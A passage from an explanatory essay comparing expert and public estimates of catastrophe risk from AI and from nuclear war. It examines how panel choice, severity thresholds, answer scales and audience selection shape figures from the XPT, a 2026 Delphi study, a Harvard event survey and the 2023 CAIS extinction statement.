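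| Share of nuclear catastrophes that end this way | Nuclear risk over 100 years | AI's 5% ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 23 |
| 3% | 0.7% | 8 |
| 7% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 23% | 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.5 |

AI ranks first unless the share is above about 23%. The nuclear specialists in the XPT implied a share of about 7%, and that was for wars that had already killed a tenth of humanity. A war that kills 10 million people should be less likely to end in extinction, so AI would lead by a factor of three or more. (The 7% covers only extinction, though, and a war might also cause a permanent collapse that some people survive.)

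This lead would disappear if AI researchers tended to give answers more than three times as high as nuclear specialists would for the same danger. The XPT's AI specialists and superforecasters differed by more than that, so a different panel could easily change the AI figure by a factor of three.

The conversion also works in the other direction. At a constant risk, 5% over a century is about 1% by 2045. The nuclear specialists gave 5% for 10 million deaths by then, so nuclear war now ranks first. But this conversion is even less certain. The AI researchers expected AI to become far more capable over those years, so a constant risk makes little sense. Humanity's permanent loss of power to AI and the deaths of 10 million people are also different outcomes, and either could happen without the other. Nobody asked the AI researchers how likely AI is to kill 10 million people, so we can't calculate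 their estimate from the answers they gave.

The order therefore depends on which panel's outcome the comparison uses, and the size of the gap depends on assumptions that neither panel made.

### A catastrophe that costs $100 billion

Some more recent figures for AI look much more alarming. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study with three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave all 24 more than a 5% chance even if companies and governments adopted practical safeguards.

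"Catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning in the Delphi survey than in the others. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An AI failure could qualify without killing anyone if it caused losses of more than $100 billion, or about $12 for each person alive. The nuclear specialists' outcome required 10 million deaths, regardless of a war's financial cost. It would be a serious mistake to compare the two sets of figures and conclude that AI is the greater danger.

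Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to estimate. The researchers warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

The response scale may also have raised the figures. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so they may have started from equal shares of 20% and adjusted too little. An expert who believed a catastrophe was 1% likely, but adjusted only halfway from 20%, would answer about 10%. This could explain why the figure for even the least worrying of the 24 risks was above 5%.

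The 24 risks also can't be added up, because they overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A 5% chance for each risk would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe only if the risks were independent.

The study does contain a proper ranking, because the same experts rated all 24 risks on the same scale. They put dangerous capabilities at the top, with a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. That ranking is useful for deciding which AI risks to work on first, but it doesn't include nuclear war or natural pandemics.

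Researchers can also leave out which group gave an estimate when they cite it. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure was the AI specialists' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

### One evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much an estimate can depend on who attends. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the hour-long event.

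The audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Even the first figure was ten times the AI researchers' 5%. People who go to hear a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, but they were also asked a different question. Kestin and Soares used the AI Impacts wording and added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a low answer to the original question and a high answer to this one.

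The answer options may have contributed too. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers counted each as its midpoint. Random choices would average 50%, and the audience's average before the event was 50.5%. This doesn't mean people answered at random, but an undecided person had little reason, given these options, to choose a figure as low as the AI researchers' median.

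The ranges also make the change look larger than it was. The median could only move from one range's midpoint to the next, here from 50% to 70%, while the average rose by about six percentage points. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. How much people's answers changed depended on what they already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
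|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and every change was an increase. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, too few to show a trend. Before the event, estimates showed no clear link to familiarity with AI risk, unlike in the AI Impacts survey and Field's. The link between knowing about AI risk and worrying about it may therefore depend on how researchers recruit participants.

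The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one. Kestin and Soares accept this, although the survey was anonymous. The audience also didn't hear an equally persuasive talk about nuclear war. If such a talk would have raised their estimate for nuclear war by as much, we can learn from the event how an evening's discussion affects estimates, but not which danger people would rank first after hearing about both.

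### Agreeing to a statement without ranking the dangers

The best-known text that mentions AI alongside other catastrophes contains no estimates. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

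A person can sign this statement whether they believe nuclear war is a hundred times as likely as AI to cause extinction or a hundredth as likely, because "alongside" doesn't specify an order or ratio. The statement also sets no minimum probability, so someone who thought extinction from AI very unlikely might still make it a priority because so few people were working on it. Someone who thought AI the greatest danger might refuse to sign because they expected the statement to help large companies get rules that suited them.

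Yet people sometimes treat the statement as a comparison. Field describes the signatories as citing risks "comparable to nuclear war", which is a stronger claim than the one they signed.

Surveys that ask whether people agree with the statement have the same limitation. Kestin and Soares compare a July 2023 poll, in which 70% of US voters agreed, with a 2024 survey, in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did, and with the audience at the 2026 talk, where 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterward. The undergraduates were less likely than the voters to call AI a global priority, but they may also have been less worried about nuclear war, and they had no way to say so in their answers.
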